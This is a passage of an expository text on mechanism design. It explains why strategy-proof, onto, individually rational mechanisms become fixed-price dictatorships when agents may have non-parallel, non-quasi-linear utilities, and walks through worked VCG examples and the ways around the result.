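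Types that fail the parallel test may still allow good mechanisms, because the test depends on the units in which payments are measured. Nehama's results extend to utilities of the form v_a − φ(z), where φ is continuous and increasing, provided the group knows φ for each agent. The square type has this form, with φ(z) = z². If both agents in the running example are known to have this type, the group can treat z² as the payment. The VCG mechanism then chooses b and sets z² to 4 for each agent, so each pays 2. Their utilities are 2 and 1, as in the original example.

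This works only if the group is sure about the squares. In the new units, agent 2 faces prices of √10 (about 3.16), 2 and 0. If she were quasi-linear instead, with the same values of 9, 5 and 0, those prices would give her utilities of about 5.84, 3 and 0. She would then want a, while agent 1 would still want b.

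## Why a non-parallel type leaves only a fixed-price dictator

The method of squared payments requires a group to know its members' preferences with more certainty than most groups can have. A member may have quasi-linear preferences or be short of cash, and only she knows which. Ma, Meir and Parkes proved that this uncertainty leaves only dictatorships. They proved it in 2016 for two agents whose preferences could take almost any form, and in 2018 for any number of agents whose preferences are almost all quasi-linear.

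### The two-agent theorem of 2016

In the earlier paper, Ma and colleagues consider two agents, at least three alternatives and a domain with all continuous, decreasing utility functions. They require unanimity instead of onto-ness. Unanimity means that if both agents like the same alternative best when everything is free, it is chosen and neither pays. Every deterministic, strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies unanimity and never pays an agent is then a full dictatorship.

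Unanimity implies that each agent can always have the other's favourite for free. Suppose agent 2 likes b best. If agent 1 also reported b as her favourite, b would win and she would pay nothing, so the price of b on her list is zero.

The rest of the proof uses conflicts between agents who dislike paying to very different degrees. Suppose agent 1 likes a best, then b, then c, and her report sets agent 2's prices at 0.1 for b and 5 for c. If agent 2 pays z, her utilities might be 1 − z for a, 10 − 20z for b and 9 − z/10 for c. Agent 2 likes b best when everything is free, but at these prices b gives her 8 and c gives her 8.5, so she wants c. Agent 1 can have b for free and prefers that to c at any price, so the agents disagree. For any positive price of b and any finite price of c, some type of agent 2 produces the same conflict. Agent 1's report must therefore either make b free for agent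 2 or make c unavailable to her.

Reports cannot all make the reporter's second choice free for the other agent. If they did, and agent 1's ranking were abc and agent 2's bac, both could have a and b for free, and they would want different ones. Reports also cannot all make the reporter's third choice unavailable. If they did, and the rankings were abc and cba, only b would be left. But agent 1 may have to pay for b, and if she dislikes paying enough, she will want c, which is free for her because it is agent 2's favourite. Ma and colleagues work through the mixed cases and find that one of the agents always gets her favourite for free.

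The proof relies on preferences that are far from quasi-linear and covers only two agents. Ma and colleagues believed that the result held for any number of agents but left the question open.

Another result in the same paper needs only one non-parallel type. If the two agents have the same domain, and it contains all quasi-linear types and at least one non-parallel type, then no mechanism meets the conditions above together with individual rationality, neutrality and anonymity (the agents' names do not matter). Under these conditions, agent 1's price for an alternative must equal the amount that agent 2 would pay to have her own favourite instead of getting that alternative for free.

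If agent 2 has the two-slope type from the previous section, with utilities 9 − z/2, 5 − z and −z, the two agents can want different alternatives. Agent 1's prices must then be 0, 8 and 18. If agent 1 is quasi-linear with values 0, 12 and 17, she wants b. Agent 2's prices are 17, 5 and 0, which give her utilities of 0.5, 0 and 0, so agent 2 wants a.

Anonymity already excludes dictators, so the result left open whether a mechanism that treats the agents unequally could give both of them some influence.

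### The 2018 theorem

The later paper drops anonymity, neutrality and unanimity, and it allows any number of agents. Ma and colleagues assume the following:

1. There are at least three alternatives.
2. Each agent's domain contains an unrestricted parallel domain, meaning a set of parallel types with unrestricted willingness to pay.
3. At least n − 1 of the n agents each have at least one possible type that is not parallel.

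Then every mechanism that is deterministic, strategy-proof, onto, individually rational and free of subsidies is a fixed-price dictatorship.

The second assumption holds if each agent's domain contains all quasi-linear types, and the third then requires only one more type per agent. With two agents, the result holds even if the group knows that agent 1 is quasi-linear, as long as agent 2 might be the two-slope type. It does not matter how unlikely that type is, because strategy-proofness has to hold for every possible type. In their published abstract, Ma and colleagues state the special case that once a domain contains all quasi-linear types and is not wholly parallel, the only mechanisms left are dictatorial.

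The theorem allows the third assumption to fail for one agent but not for two, because two agents with parallel types could run a weighted VCG mechanism between themselves.

A mechanism cannot cope with a single odd type by treating it as a special case, for example by using another rule when agent 2 reports that type and the VCG mechanism otherwise. Agent 2's prices cannot depend on her own report, so she faces the same price list whether she reports the odd type or a quasi-linear one. The mechanism can change only the other agents' prices, and the proof shows that this is not enough.

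### Ignoring the non-parallel types at first

The proof begins with the reports in which every type is parallel, because Roberts' theorem for parallel types applies there. Shrinking a domain can break onto-ness, as it did in the voting example with the additional ranking abc, but it preserves all the other conditions.

Ma and colleagues show that this cannot happen here. Suppose a never wins when all types are parallel. If agent 1's price for a were finite when all the others report parallel types, she could have a parallel type that would pay more than this price for a and nothing for any other alternative. Because her price list is standard, a would be her only favourite and would have to win, which contradicts the assumption. Her price for a must therefore be infinite, as must every other agent's.

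Now let agent 2 report a non-parallel type while everyone except agents 1 and 2 still reports a parallel one. If agent 1's price for a were finite, she could again have a parallel type that wants only a. Everyone except agent 2 would then be reporting a parallel type, so agent 2's price for a would be infinite and a could not be chosen. Agent 1's price for a is therefore infinite in this case too.

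The same argument then applies with two non-parallel agents, with three, and so on, until every agent's price for a is infinite whatever the others report. So a never wins anywhere on the whole domain, and the mechanism is not onto.

The proof works because, for every alternative and every finite price, each agent has a parallel type that wants only that alternative. In voting without money, Kruger and Sanver's condition that each alternative must be the sole first choice of some type plays the same role.

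The mechanism therefore meets all five conditions on the parallel types. By Roberts' theorem for these types, when all types are parallel, the mechanism is, apart from ties, a generalized weighted VCG mechanism with a weight k_i for each agent and a constant C_a for each alternative.

Each agent's price list depends only on the other agents' reports. So if everyone else's type is parallel, agent 2 faces her weighted VCG prices even when her own type isn't parallel.

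### Why two agents cannot both have influence

The only remaining question is which prices the other agents face when agent 2 reports a non-parallel type. If another agent also has a positive weight, no prices work.

Suppose there are two agents with equal weights and no constants. Agent 1 is quasi-linear and agent 2 is the two-slope type. Here are agent 2's VCG prices for two of agent 1's possible types:

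| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 likes b best:** her willingness to pay | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent 2's prices | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent 2's utility at these prices | 4.5 | 5 | −20 |
| **Agent 1 likes c best:** her willingness to pay | 0 | 12 | 17 |
| Agent 2's prices | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 2's utility at these prices | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When agent 1 likes b best, agent 2 wants b, so b must win and agent 1 must want it too. If agent 1's prices for a and b are t_a and t_b, then 20 − t_b ≥ 11 − t_a, so b costs her at most 9 more than a.

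When agent 1 likes c best, agent 2 wants a, so a must win. Agent 1 must then like a at least as much as b after payments, although a is worth nothing to her and b is worth 12. This requires 0 − t_a ≥ 12 − t_b, so b must cost her at least 12 more than a.

Agent 1's prices depend only on agent 2's report, which is the same in both cases. Since b cannot cost both at most 9 more and at least 12 more than a, the mechanism cannot be strategy-proof.

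Suppose the group treats agent 2 as quasi-linear, with her actual willingness to pay of 18, 5 and 0 for a, b and c. Agent 1 then faces prices of 0, 13 and 18. When agent 1 likes b best, a wins with a total value of 29 to b's 25, and agent 2 pays 9 and gets a utility of 4.5. If agent 2 claimed to be quasi-linear with values of 9, 5 and 0, she would get b for free, with a utility of 5, so she gains by lying.

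Suppose the group instead treats agent 2 as having values of 13, 5 and 0 for a, b and c, so that agent 1's price for b is only 8 higher than her price for a. When agent 1 likes c best, b and c now tie at 17, ahead of a at 13. Agent 2 gets either b for 5 or c for free, and her utility is 0 in both cases. By claiming that a is worth 18, she could get it for 17 and have a utility of 0.5. A compromise such as 15, 5 and 0 fails both when agent 1 likes c best and in the earlier case.

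The conflict arises because agent 2's premium for a over b varies. She would pay 8 more for a if b were free, but 13 more at her floor, where b costs 5. So she prefers b when b is free and a costs 9, but prefers a when b costs 5 and a costs 12 more. Agent 1's price difference between a and b has to match agent 2's premium exactly, or at some reports the two agents will want different alternatives. If agent 2 were parallel, her report would reveal a single premium. Here the premium depends on how well off she is, which depends on agent 1's report, but agent 1's prices cannot depend on agent 1's own report.

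This also shows why the theorem needs a third alternative. Agent 1's liking for c raises the prices of both a and b for agent 2 and pushes her towards her floor. With only a and b, one of them would always be free for her.

The square type, with utilities 9 − z², 5 − z² and −z², fails in the opposite direction because its premium shrinks as the agent pays more. If agent 1's willingness to pay is 8.5, 10 and 0, agent 2 faces prices of 1.5, 0 and 10 and wants a, so b must cost agent 1 at least 1.5 more than a. If agent 1's willingness to pay is 0, 1 and 3, agent 2 faces prices of 3, 2 and 0 and wants b, so b must cost agent 1 at most 1 more than a, which contradicts the first requirement.

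### The general argument

Ma and colleagues turn this into a proof for any weights and constants. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both have positive weights. At most one agent has only parallel types, so agent 1 or agent 2 must have a non-parallel type. Say it is agent 2, and let a be her favourite alternative when everything is free.

Her premium for a over some other alternative b must then vary. If her premium for a over every alternative were constant, her premium for any alternative over another would be too, since it is the difference between two of those premiums. Alternative b also cannot be her worst, because the test compares the worst alternative with others only at the floor.

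Let D be her premium for a over b when b is free, and D′ her premium when b costs a positive amount z*. Suppose D′ is larger than D, as it is for the two-slope type. All other agents have parallel types and are willing to pay nothing for any alternative, so they add nothing to the totals.

Agent 1 has a possible type that makes b free for agent 2, makes a cost slightly more than D, and makes everything else cost more than agent 2 is willing to pay. Agent 2 then wants b, and agent 1 must agree. In the limit, agent 1's price for b can therefore exceed her price for a by at most

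(k₂D + C_a − C_b) / k₁.

Agent 1 also has a possible type that makes agent 2's worst alternative free, makes b cost z*, and makes a cost slightly less than z* + D′. Agent 2 then wants a, and for agent 1 to agree, her price for b must exceed her price for a by at least

(k₂D′ + C_a − C_b) / k₁.

Since D′ is larger than D and k₂ is positive, they cannot both hold. If D′ is smaller than D, a similar argument gives a contradiction in the other direction.

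Changing the constants or the positive weights moves both limits but does not close the gap between them, which is k₂(D′ − D)/k₁. In the example, the limits are 8 and 13. Giving agent 2 a hundredth of agent 1's weight changes them to 0.08 and 0.13, which are still incompatible. The contradiction disappears only if one of the two agents has zero weight.

Nehama, following Roberts, uses a shorter argument of this kind for mechanisms that never charge anybody. If the chosen alternative must still maximize a weighted sum, an agent with a positive weight can get any alternative by exaggerating enough. Without payments, exaggerating costs her nothing, so she has a reason to lie unless she always gets her favourite. Two agents cannot both always get their favourites, so only one can have a positive weight. When a mechanism does charge, the payments normally remove the reason to exaggerate, and only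 a non-parallel type restores it.

### How much a nearly parallel agent can gain

Any difference between the premiums, however small, leads to the contradiction. Suppose agent 2's utilities are 9 − 0.99z, 5 − z and −z. Her premium for a over b is about 4.04 when b is free and about 4.09 at the floor, and this difference is enough for the theorem.

But the theorem is about exact strategy-proofness, and a type like this can gain little by lying. If the group runs the VCG mechanism with her true willingness to pay of about 9.09, 5 and 0, she can never gain more than 0.05 by misreporting, whatever the others do. The two-slope agent can gain up to 2.5 under the same mechanism, when b is free for her and a costs 13. A group whose members are nearly quasi-linear might reasonably accept a possible gain of 0.05. But it would have to know how far from quasi-linear its members can be, and a member with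 a tight budget can be very far from it.

### The dictator's prices

Roberts' theorem requires at least one positive weight, and the contradiction rules out two. Exactly one agent therefore has a positive weight. Let it be agent 1. If all the others have parallel types, her weighted VCG prices reduce to

z_a = (max over b of C_b − C_a) / k₁.

These are fixed prices, like the 0, 2 and 7 in the earlier example, so agent 1 is already a fixed-price dictator when the other agents have parallel types.

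The remaining step is to show that the dictator's prices do not change when other agents report non-parallel types. Otherwise, agent 2 might still have some influence through her non-parallel type, even though her weight is zero. Ma and colleagues rule this out by adding non-parallel agents one at a time.

Suppose everyone except agent 2 has a parallel type, and agent 1 has a single favourite, b, at prices of 0, 2 and 7. Agent 1 faces these prices whichever parallel type agent 2 reports, so b wins. If another alternative had a finite price for agent 2, she would have a parallel type that wanted only that alternative, which contradicts b winning. Agent 2 can therefore get only b, and since her price list must contain a zero, b is free for her. Her list does not depend on her own report, so it is the same when she reports a non-parallel type.

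Now suppose that agent 2's non-parallel report raised agent 1's price for b from 2 to 3. Let agent 1 be quasi-linear, with values of 0.3 for a, 2.5 for b and 0 for the third alternative. At the original prices, b is her only favourite, giving her 0.5 while a gives her 0.3, so agent 2 can get only b. At the new prices, b gives agent 1 −0.5, so she chooses a. The outcome would have to be both b and a, which is impossible, so the price cannot rise.

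The price of b also cannot fall from 2 to 1. If agent 1's values are 0.3, 1.5 and 0, a is her only favourite at the original prices, so agent 2 can get only a. But at the new prices, agent 1 wants b.

The general proof compares the alternative whose price has changed with another whose price has not moved in the same direction. Standard price lists always contain such an alternative, because they have no negative prices and at least one price of zero. If one price rises, the alternative that is free on the new list cannot have risen in price. If one price falls, the alternative that was free on the old list cannot have become cheaper.

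With two agents, this completes the proof. With more, it shows that agent 1's prices stay the same when one other agent has a non-parallel type. The argument about agent 2's list then applies when one of the agents she faces is non-parallel, so agent 1's prices are also fixed when two others are non-parallel. After n − 1 rounds, agent 1's prices are the same whatever the others report. This last step does not require agent 1's own type to be parallel, because her prices do not depend on it and the agreement condition always gives her one of her favourites.

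### When the dictator is indifferent

If the dictator has a single favourite at her prices, the proof also determines what everyone else pays, which is nothing.

If two alternatives are tied for the dictator, the other agents may have to pay. In the earlier example, a VCG mechanism settled a tie between b and c. The same method works for agents of any type, because every type is parallel when there are only two alternatives.

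Suppose agent 1 is the dictator, and for a, b and c her prices are 0, 2 and 7 and her values are 0, 2 and 5. Her utility is 0 from a or b and −2 from c. Agent 2, the two-slope type, would pay up to 8 to have a instead of getting b for free. Agent 3 would pay up to 3 to have b instead of a. Alternative a wins and agent 2 pays 3, which gives her a utility of 7.5, compared with 5 from b. Agent 2's varying premium causes no problem here, because c is unavailable and b is always free for her.

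If agent 1's value for b is 2.1 instead, b wins and neither of the others pays. If that value is 1.9, agent 2 gets a for free. The other agents therefore pay only at exact ties.

When three or more alternatives are tied, the remaining agents face the original problem again. Ma and colleagues mention that another fixed-price dictatorship can break the tie. By their theorem, this is the only way to break it if three of the tied alternatives can each win and all but at most one of the remaining agents have types that are non-parallel over those alternatives. One of the remaining agents is then a second dictator, who chooses whenever the first has no preference.

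### When the dictator cannot be charged

Ma and colleagues give two conditions that would turn the fixed-price dictator into a full dictator, who never pays.

One condition is voluntary participation, which lets any agent walk away, accept what the others choose without her, and pay nothing. Suppose the dictator chooses b at a price of 2. If the others would also choose b without her, she does better to walk away and get it for free. Every alternative must be a possible choice for the others, so all her prices must be zero. Voluntary participation is stronger than individual rationality, and it also requires a rule for what happens when any one member is missing.

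The other condition, Pareto efficiency, means that no other choice of alternative and payments would make somebody better off and nobody worse off without reducing the total that the mechanism collects. If Pareto efficiency replaces onto-ness, one agent with one non-parallel type is enough for the dictatorship result.

Efficiency here implies that the mechanism is onto, meaning that every alternative wins for some preferences. For any alternative a, suppose agent 1 would pay 1 for a and nothing for any other alternative, and nobody else would pay anything for any alternative. If another alternative b won, individual rationality and no subsidy would mean that nobody pays. Choosing a for free would then be better for agent 1 and no worse for anyone else, so a must win.

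Efficiency also requires the constants to be equal. If C_a were larger than C_b, an agent with a positive weight could slightly prefer b to a while everyone else was indifferent. Alternative a would still win and nobody would pay, although b would be better for her and no worse for the others. When the constants are equal, all of a dictator's prices are zero.

Letting two agents with parallel types share the decision while the agent with the non-parallel type has zero weight is inefficient, as an example shows. Suppose agent 1 has zero weight and agents 2 and 3 have equal weights. Agent 2 is willing to pay 8, 10 and 0 for alternatives a, b and c, and agent 3 is willing to pay 1, 0 and 4. Alternative b wins with a total of 10, agent 2 pays 4 and agent 3 pays nothing, so their gains are 6 and 0. If agent 1 would pay 5 for a, the group could choose a and charge her the 4 instead of agent 2.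 Agent 2 would then gain 8 and agents 1 and 3 would gain 1 each, so all three would be better off.

A full dictator pays nothing, so nobody can improve the outcome by taking over her payment. Someone could still pay her to accept a different alternative, and if efficiency allowed for such deals, a full dictatorship would be inefficient too. The result therefore makes sense only if payments in the efficiency comparison, like those in the mechanism, cannot be negative.

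## What each condition does, and which mechanisms appear when it is dropped

Each condition in the dictatorship theorem excludes mechanisms that would otherwise work on some domains. Without strategy-proofness, a group could choose the alternative with the highest total reported value and charge nobody. The other conditions exclude less obvious mechanisms, including some that a group might want to use.

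### Ruling out alternatives in advance

Suppose the group gives up the onto condition and decides beforehand that only a and b can win. Every type is parallel when there are only two alternatives, so a weighted VCG mechanism between them works for any types. Let agent 1 be quasi-linear with values 0, 6 and 10 for a, b and c, and let agent 2 be the two-slope type, with utilities 9 − z/2, 5 − z and −z. Agent 2 would pay up to 8 for a rather than get b for free, and agent 1 would pay up to 6 to have b instead of a. So a wins and agent 2 pays 6, which leaves her with a utility of 6, compared with 5 if b had won.

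With two alternatives, a strategy-proof rule does not have to maximize a weighted sum of values. Majority voting without payments is strategy-proof, and so is a rule for three agents under which b wins if at least two of them would pay 5 or more to have it instead of a. An agent pays 5 if b would not win without her support, and otherwise pays nothing. *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* (Marchant and Mishra, 2015) shows that, under a mild condition on the range of the rule, every rule that payments can make strategy-proof maximizes a generalized utility function, of which a weighted sum is one kind. If values are unbounded and an independence condition replaces the range condition, the rule must maximize a weighted sum, as in Roberts' theorem.

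If three or more alternatives can still win, the dictatorship theorem applies to them, provided that at least n − 1 agents have non-parallel types over them. Whether it applies can therefore depend on which alternatives the group rules out. Suppose a fourth alternative, d, gives the two-slope agent a utility of 3 − z, and all the other possible types are quasi-linear. If the group rules out c, her premium for a over b is still 8 when b is free and 10 when she is only as well off as she would be with d for free, so only a dictatorship works. If the group rules out a instead, her utility has the same slope for all three remaining alternatives, and the VCG mechanism works.

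Removing an agent's worst alternative can also help, because it improves the worst outcome she could face. Suppose an agent has savings of 6 and values a, b, c and d at 9, 5, 0 and 4. If c can win, she might want to pay more than her savings for a, so her type is not parallel. Without c, she would never pay more than 5 for a, which she can afford. But the group has to exclude an alternative before it knows how much anyone wants it.

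### Letting chance decide

The group could also keep all its alternatives and toss a coin. On heads, agent 1 picks any alternative for free. On tails, the group runs the VCG mechanism between a and b. With the same two agents as before, heads leads to c, and tails leads to a, with agent 2 paying 6. Every alternative can win, the group never pays anyone, and no agent ends up worse off than if she got her worst alternative for free. Both agents have some influence, whatever their types.

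If a coin toss chooses between two deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms, an agent cannot gain by lying whichever way the coin lands, so she cannot gain by lying before the toss. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026), which is about dividing goods fairly, calls any random draw between deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms "universally truthful". Agents have no reason to lie under such a draw, whatever their attitudes to risk. Other randomized mechanisms give agents a reason to be honest only if they care solely about their expected value.

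Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule for ranked ballots without payments is a random mixture of rules that each depend on one agent's ballot or always choose from the same two alternatives. The coin toss can lead to an alternative that everybody likes less than another one. For example, tails leads to a or b even if both agents like c best. As a corollary, Gibbard showed that a strategy-proof rule that never chooses such an alternative must be a random dictatorship, which draws an agent by lot and adopts her first choice.

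A random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose agent 1 values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 0, 9 and 10. Picking the dictator by a fair coin toss gives each agent an expected value of 5, though both would prefer b for certain. Gibbard found that only ordinary dictatorships remain if the mechanism must also never choose a lottery when everybody prefers another one.

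*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) describes a larger class of rules, which use scores, by counting fewer lies as successful than Gibbard does. If an agent ranks a first, b second and c third, whether she prefers b for certain to an even chance of a or c depends on how strongly she feels about each. Gibbard's definition counts a lie that exchanges one of these outcomes for the other as successful, and the paper's definition does not. An agent who knows how strongly she feels could still gain from such a lie.

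Gibbard's theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between alternatives. If agents may be indifferent, the group can appoint a dictator and let a "prime henchman" choose among the dictator's favourites. This rule is strategy-proof but is not one of the mixtures that Gibbard describes. The theorem does not cover payments either, so a group that can charge its members may have other randomized mechanisms available.

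### Leaving some agents out

If two agents are certain to be parallel, the theorem does not apply, and they can share power through a weighted VCG mechanism. Suppose the two quasi-linear agents from the first example, with values 0, 6, 10 and 9, 5, 0, decide for a group of three. They choose b and pay 4 each. The third agent faces a price of zero for b and an infinite price for a and c, so her type can be anything, but she has no influence on the outcome, even if she would pay 100 for a.

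If only one agent is certain to be parallel, the theorem applies, but she does not have to be the dictator. A fixed-price dictatorship is strategy-proof for every type, so the group can also appoint an agent whose preferences it knows little about.

Ma and colleagues show that sharing power in this way is never Pareto efficient if all the other conditions hold and the agent with zero weight may have any willingness to pay. The earlier example of this used equal weights, and unequal weights do not help. Suppose agent 3's willingness to pay counts twice as much as agent 2's, and agent 1 has a weight of zero:

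| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (weight 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (weight 1) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 3 (weight 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted total | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Alternative b wins. Agent 2 pays 8, because c would win without her, and agent 3 pays nothing. If the group chose a instead and collected the 8 from agent 1, everybody would be better off. Similar numbers exist for any two positive weights.

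When Pareto efficiency replaces the onto condition, a single non-parallel type of a single agent is enough for a dictatorship. As in the main theorem, the agent with that type cannot share power with anyone, so either she has all of it or the others do. If the others do, efficiency prevents two of them from sharing it, so one of them is the dictator. Efficiency also requires equal constants, so the dictator pays nothing.

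### Letting agents walk away

Voluntary participation, under which any agent can walk away, also makes all the dictator's prices zero. Individual rationality only requires that an agent's list include some alternative priced no higher than her willingness to pay for it, whereas voluntary participation requires a price of zero for the alternative that would win without her.

The VCG mechanism always meets this requirement. A dictator who faces prices of 0, 2 and 7 for a, b and c would also have no reason to leave if the group always chose a in her absence, since she can have a for free. But then the remaining agents would have no say. Ma and colleagues require the remaining agents to use a mechanism that meets the same conditions as the original, including the onto condition. The remaining agents could therefore also choose b or c, so the dictator's prices for these must be zero too.

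### Shifting all of an agent's prices

Individual rationality and no subsidy together require an agent's lowest price to be zero, which fixes the level of her prices. If the group drops one of these conditions, it can add the same amount to all her prices. This doesn't change a quasi-linear agent's choice, but for other types it changes which payments matter and can move them out of the range in which the agent's premiums vary.

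Suppose agent 2's utility is 9 − z from a and −z from c. Her utility from b is 7 − 3z for payments up to 1 and 5 − z for higher payments, perhaps because she resents paying for b at all. Her premium for a over b is 2 when b is free and 4 at her floor, so her type is not parallel.

An ordinary VCG mechanism gives agent 2 a reason to lie. She is willing to pay 9 for a, 5 for b and 0 for the third alternative. If agent 1's values are 0, 3 and 0, then a wins and agent 2 pays 3, for a utility of 6. By lying, she could get b for free, for a utility of 7. If all her prices rise by 1, a costs 4 and b costs 1. Her utility is then 5 from a and 4 from b, so she wants a and has no reason to lie. At any payment of 1 or more, she behaves like a quasi-linear agent with values 9, 5 and 0.

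Ma and colleagues turn this into a general test. Choose a payment z*, and find the agent's utility from the alternative that she likes least when she has to pay z* whatever wins. Let p_a(z*) be the payment for a that brings her down to this utility. Her type is parallel with respect to z* if, for any two alternatives with u_a(z*) ≥ u_b(z*),

u_a(z + p_a(z*) − p_b(z*)) = u_b(z) for every z from z* to p_b(z*).

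If z* is 0, this is the ordinary parallel test. If z* is 1, agent 2's lowest utility is −1, from c. Her utility falls to that level if she pays 10 for a, 6 for b or 1 for c, and she is willing to pay 4 more for a than for b throughout the range.

The corresponding mechanism is a generalized weighted VCG mechanism that uses p_a(z*) as each agent's willingness to pay and adds z* to every payment, so the lowest price on each list is z*. It is strategy-proof if all types are parallel with respect to z*. It is individually rational if z* is zero or negative, and it satisfies no subsidy if z* is zero or positive.

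Quasi-linear types are parallel with respect to every z*, so agent 1 does not pay the extra charge. Agent 2 pays it whatever she reports, because she would otherwise have a reason to claim to be quasi-linear.

The charge breaks individual rationality. If agent 1's values are 0, 4 and 10, then c wins, and agent 2 pays 1 for her worst alternative. She can never be worse off than this, because some alternative always costs her exactly 1.

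### Paying an agent to make her parallel

A negative z* means that the group pays the agent, and this can make even the two-slope type parallel. If the group pays her 18 whichever alternative wins, her utilities are 18 from a, 23 from b and 18 from c. Alternative a is her favourite when there are no payments, but here it ties with c for worst, because money counts only half as much under a. The test compares the worst alternatives with the others at only one utility level, so it no longer matters that her premium for a changes.

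With a z* of −18, the mechanism treats agent 2 as if her values were 0, 5 and 0. Agent 1's values are still 0, 6 and 10, so the totals are 0, 11 and 10, and b wins. Agent 2's prices are −8, −14 and −18, which give her utilities of 13, 19 and 18, so she wants b. Agent 1 faces prices of 5, 0 and 5 and also wants b. Both agents have influence and neither has a reason to lie, but the group pays 14 to agent 2 and collects nothing from agent 1. As with the extra charge, agent 2's lowest price has to be −18 whatever type she reports.

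Nehama's earlier example, in which a VCG mechanism worked only if it paid the agent, passes the test with a z* of −3. But the subsidy has to grow with the agent's values. If the two-slope agent valued a at 109 instead of 9, the subsidy would have to be 218. If her value for a might be arbitrarily high, no fixed subsidy is enough.

### When money can have two costs

Ma and colleagues use this to prove a second dictatorship theorem, which does not assume individual rationality or no subsidy. For each alternative a, agent i's utility when she pays z is either v_a − α_i z or v_a − β_i z, where α_i and β_i are different positive slopes. Her values v_a can be any real numbers, and her slopes can vary across alternatives in any combination. If there are at least three alternatives and every agent's domain contains all these types, then every deterministic, onto and strategy-proof mechanism is a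 fixed-price dictatorship.

The two slopes can be as close as 1 and 1.001, and they can be the same for every agent. The designer may even know both slopes, but does not know which one an agent has for which alternative.

The proof starts with the types that have the same slope for every alternative. Suppose for simplicity that the possible slopes are 1 and 1/2 for everybody, and consider the types with slope 1 throughout. These types are quasi-linear, and the mechanism is still onto when everybody reports one of them, for the same reason as in the main theorem. Roberts' theorem then implies that the mechanism chooses by a weighted sum for these reports. The weights and constants determine the differences between an agent's prices for the alternatives, but not the level of her prices. For example, agent 2's report could still raise all of agent 1's prices by 4.

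Agent 1's mixed types, which have different slopes for different alternatives, limit this freedom. Suppose agent 2 has the same premium for a over b in two different quasi-linear reports, but agent 1's prices for a and b are 3 and 1 after one report and 7 and 5 after the other. Consider two mixed types of agent 1, both of which value c so little that they never want it:

| Agent 1's utility from a and b | At prices 3 and 1 | At prices 7 and 5 | Price of a at which her choice changes |
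|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − z and 7 − z/2 | 7 and 6.5, wants a | 3 and 4.5, wants b | 4 |
| 9 − z/2 and 10 − z | 7.5 and 9, wants b | 5.5 and 5, wants a | 6 |

Suppose agent 2 now reports a very slightly higher premium for a over b. By weak monotonicity, this cannot move the choice from a to b. The type in the upper row got a at the low prices and must still get it, so a can now cost her at most about 4. The type in the lower row got a at the high prices and must also still get it, so a must cost at least about 6. This is a contradiction, because agent 1's prices cannot depend on her own type.

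In their version of this step, Ma and colleagues use two mixed types with the same slopes and slightly different values of b. They apply the formula for agent 2's price differences to a mixed report by agent 1, although they derive it only for reports with a single slope. The argument above uses two types with opposite slopes and does not rely on the formula for a mixed report.

Agent 2's report can therefore affect agent 1's price for a only through agent 2's premium for a over b. The same argument with c in place of b shows that it can do so only through her premium for a over c. Agent 2 can change either premium without changing the other, so her report cannot affect the price. The proof needs a third alternative for this step. Her report cannot affect agent 1's price for b either. But if both agents have positive weights, the difference between these two prices must change with agent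 2's premium for a over b. So only one agent has a positive weight.

Agent 1 is the agent with the positive weight. The differences between her prices are now constant, but the others' reports might still affect their level. Suppose agent 2 switches from one quasi-linear report to another and all of agent 1's prices rise. One mixed type of agent 1 would then switch from a to b, so agent 2's premium for a over b cannot have risen. The opposite mixed type would switch from b to a, so the premium cannot have fallen either. The same holds for every pair of alternatives, so agent 1's prices can change only if all of agent 2's premiums stay the same.

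Two reports with identical premiums also lead to the same prices, because each leads to the same prices as any third report whose premiums differ from theirs. Changing the other agents' reports one at a time then shows that agent 1's prices stay the same whenever the others report a slope of 1 throughout.

It remains to show that the other agents' mixed reports cannot change these prices. If agent 1 has a single favourite, *a*, at the fixed prices, every other alternative has an infinite price for agent 2, for the same reason as in the main theorem, so she cannot get any of them with a mixed report. Now suppose that a mixed report by agent 2 changed agent 1's prices. Then some type of agent 1 would want only one alternative, *a*, at the old prices and only a different one, *b*, at the new prices. This type could be quasi-linear if the difference between two prices changed, and mixed if all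 the prices moved by the same amount. The outcome would have to be both *a* and *b*, which is impossible, so the prices cannot change.

As in the main theorem, repeating the argument, adding one agent at a time, extends the result to all agents. The main theorem needs standard price lists to ensure that the dictator's prices do not all move together, but here the dictator's own mixed types ensure this.

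If we drop both individual rationality and no subsidy, the dictator's fixed prices can be any numbers, and the other agents may have to pay even when she is not indifferent. The mechanism could always charge agent 2 a fee of 5, or charge a fee that depends on the dictator's choice, as long as agent 2's report does not affect it.

Like the main theorem, this result concerns exact strategy-proofness. If the slopes are 1 and 1.001 and the amounts are moderate, agents can gain very little by lying in a VCG mechanism, as in the earlier example with a slope of 0.99.

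### When the group learns more from outside

Dictatorship is forced here by uncertainty about which slope goes with which alternative, so reliable information about this would help. Suppose a is a project that agent 2 would pay for next year, and the group knows that this halves how much a payment lowers her utility. The group then knows that her slope is 1/2 for a and 1 for the other two alternatives, although it does not know her values. It can calculate VCG payments from the reported values as usual and double her payment if a wins.

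When agent 1 values a, b and c at 0, 6 and 10 and agent 2 values them at 9, 5 and 0, agent 2's VCG prices of 10, 4 and 0 become 20, 4 and 0. Her utilities at these prices are −1, 1 and 0, so she wants b, which also has the highest total value. This mechanism works for any values and meets all five conditions. It does not contradict the main theorem, because an agent with known slopes of 1/2, 1 and 1 cannot have every parallel type that the theorem requires.

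*Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) gives a general framework for such cases. The designer divides the domain into parts, which may overlap, and prepares a mechanism for each. Someone then tells the designer a part that contains the agents' true preferences, and the designer uses the mechanism for that part. The larger the parts, the less the designer needs to know. In the two-slope case with three alternatives, there could be one part for each of the eight ways of assigning slopes to an agent's alternatives. The information cannot come from the agent herself, because it would then be part of her report and the dictatorship theorem would apply again.

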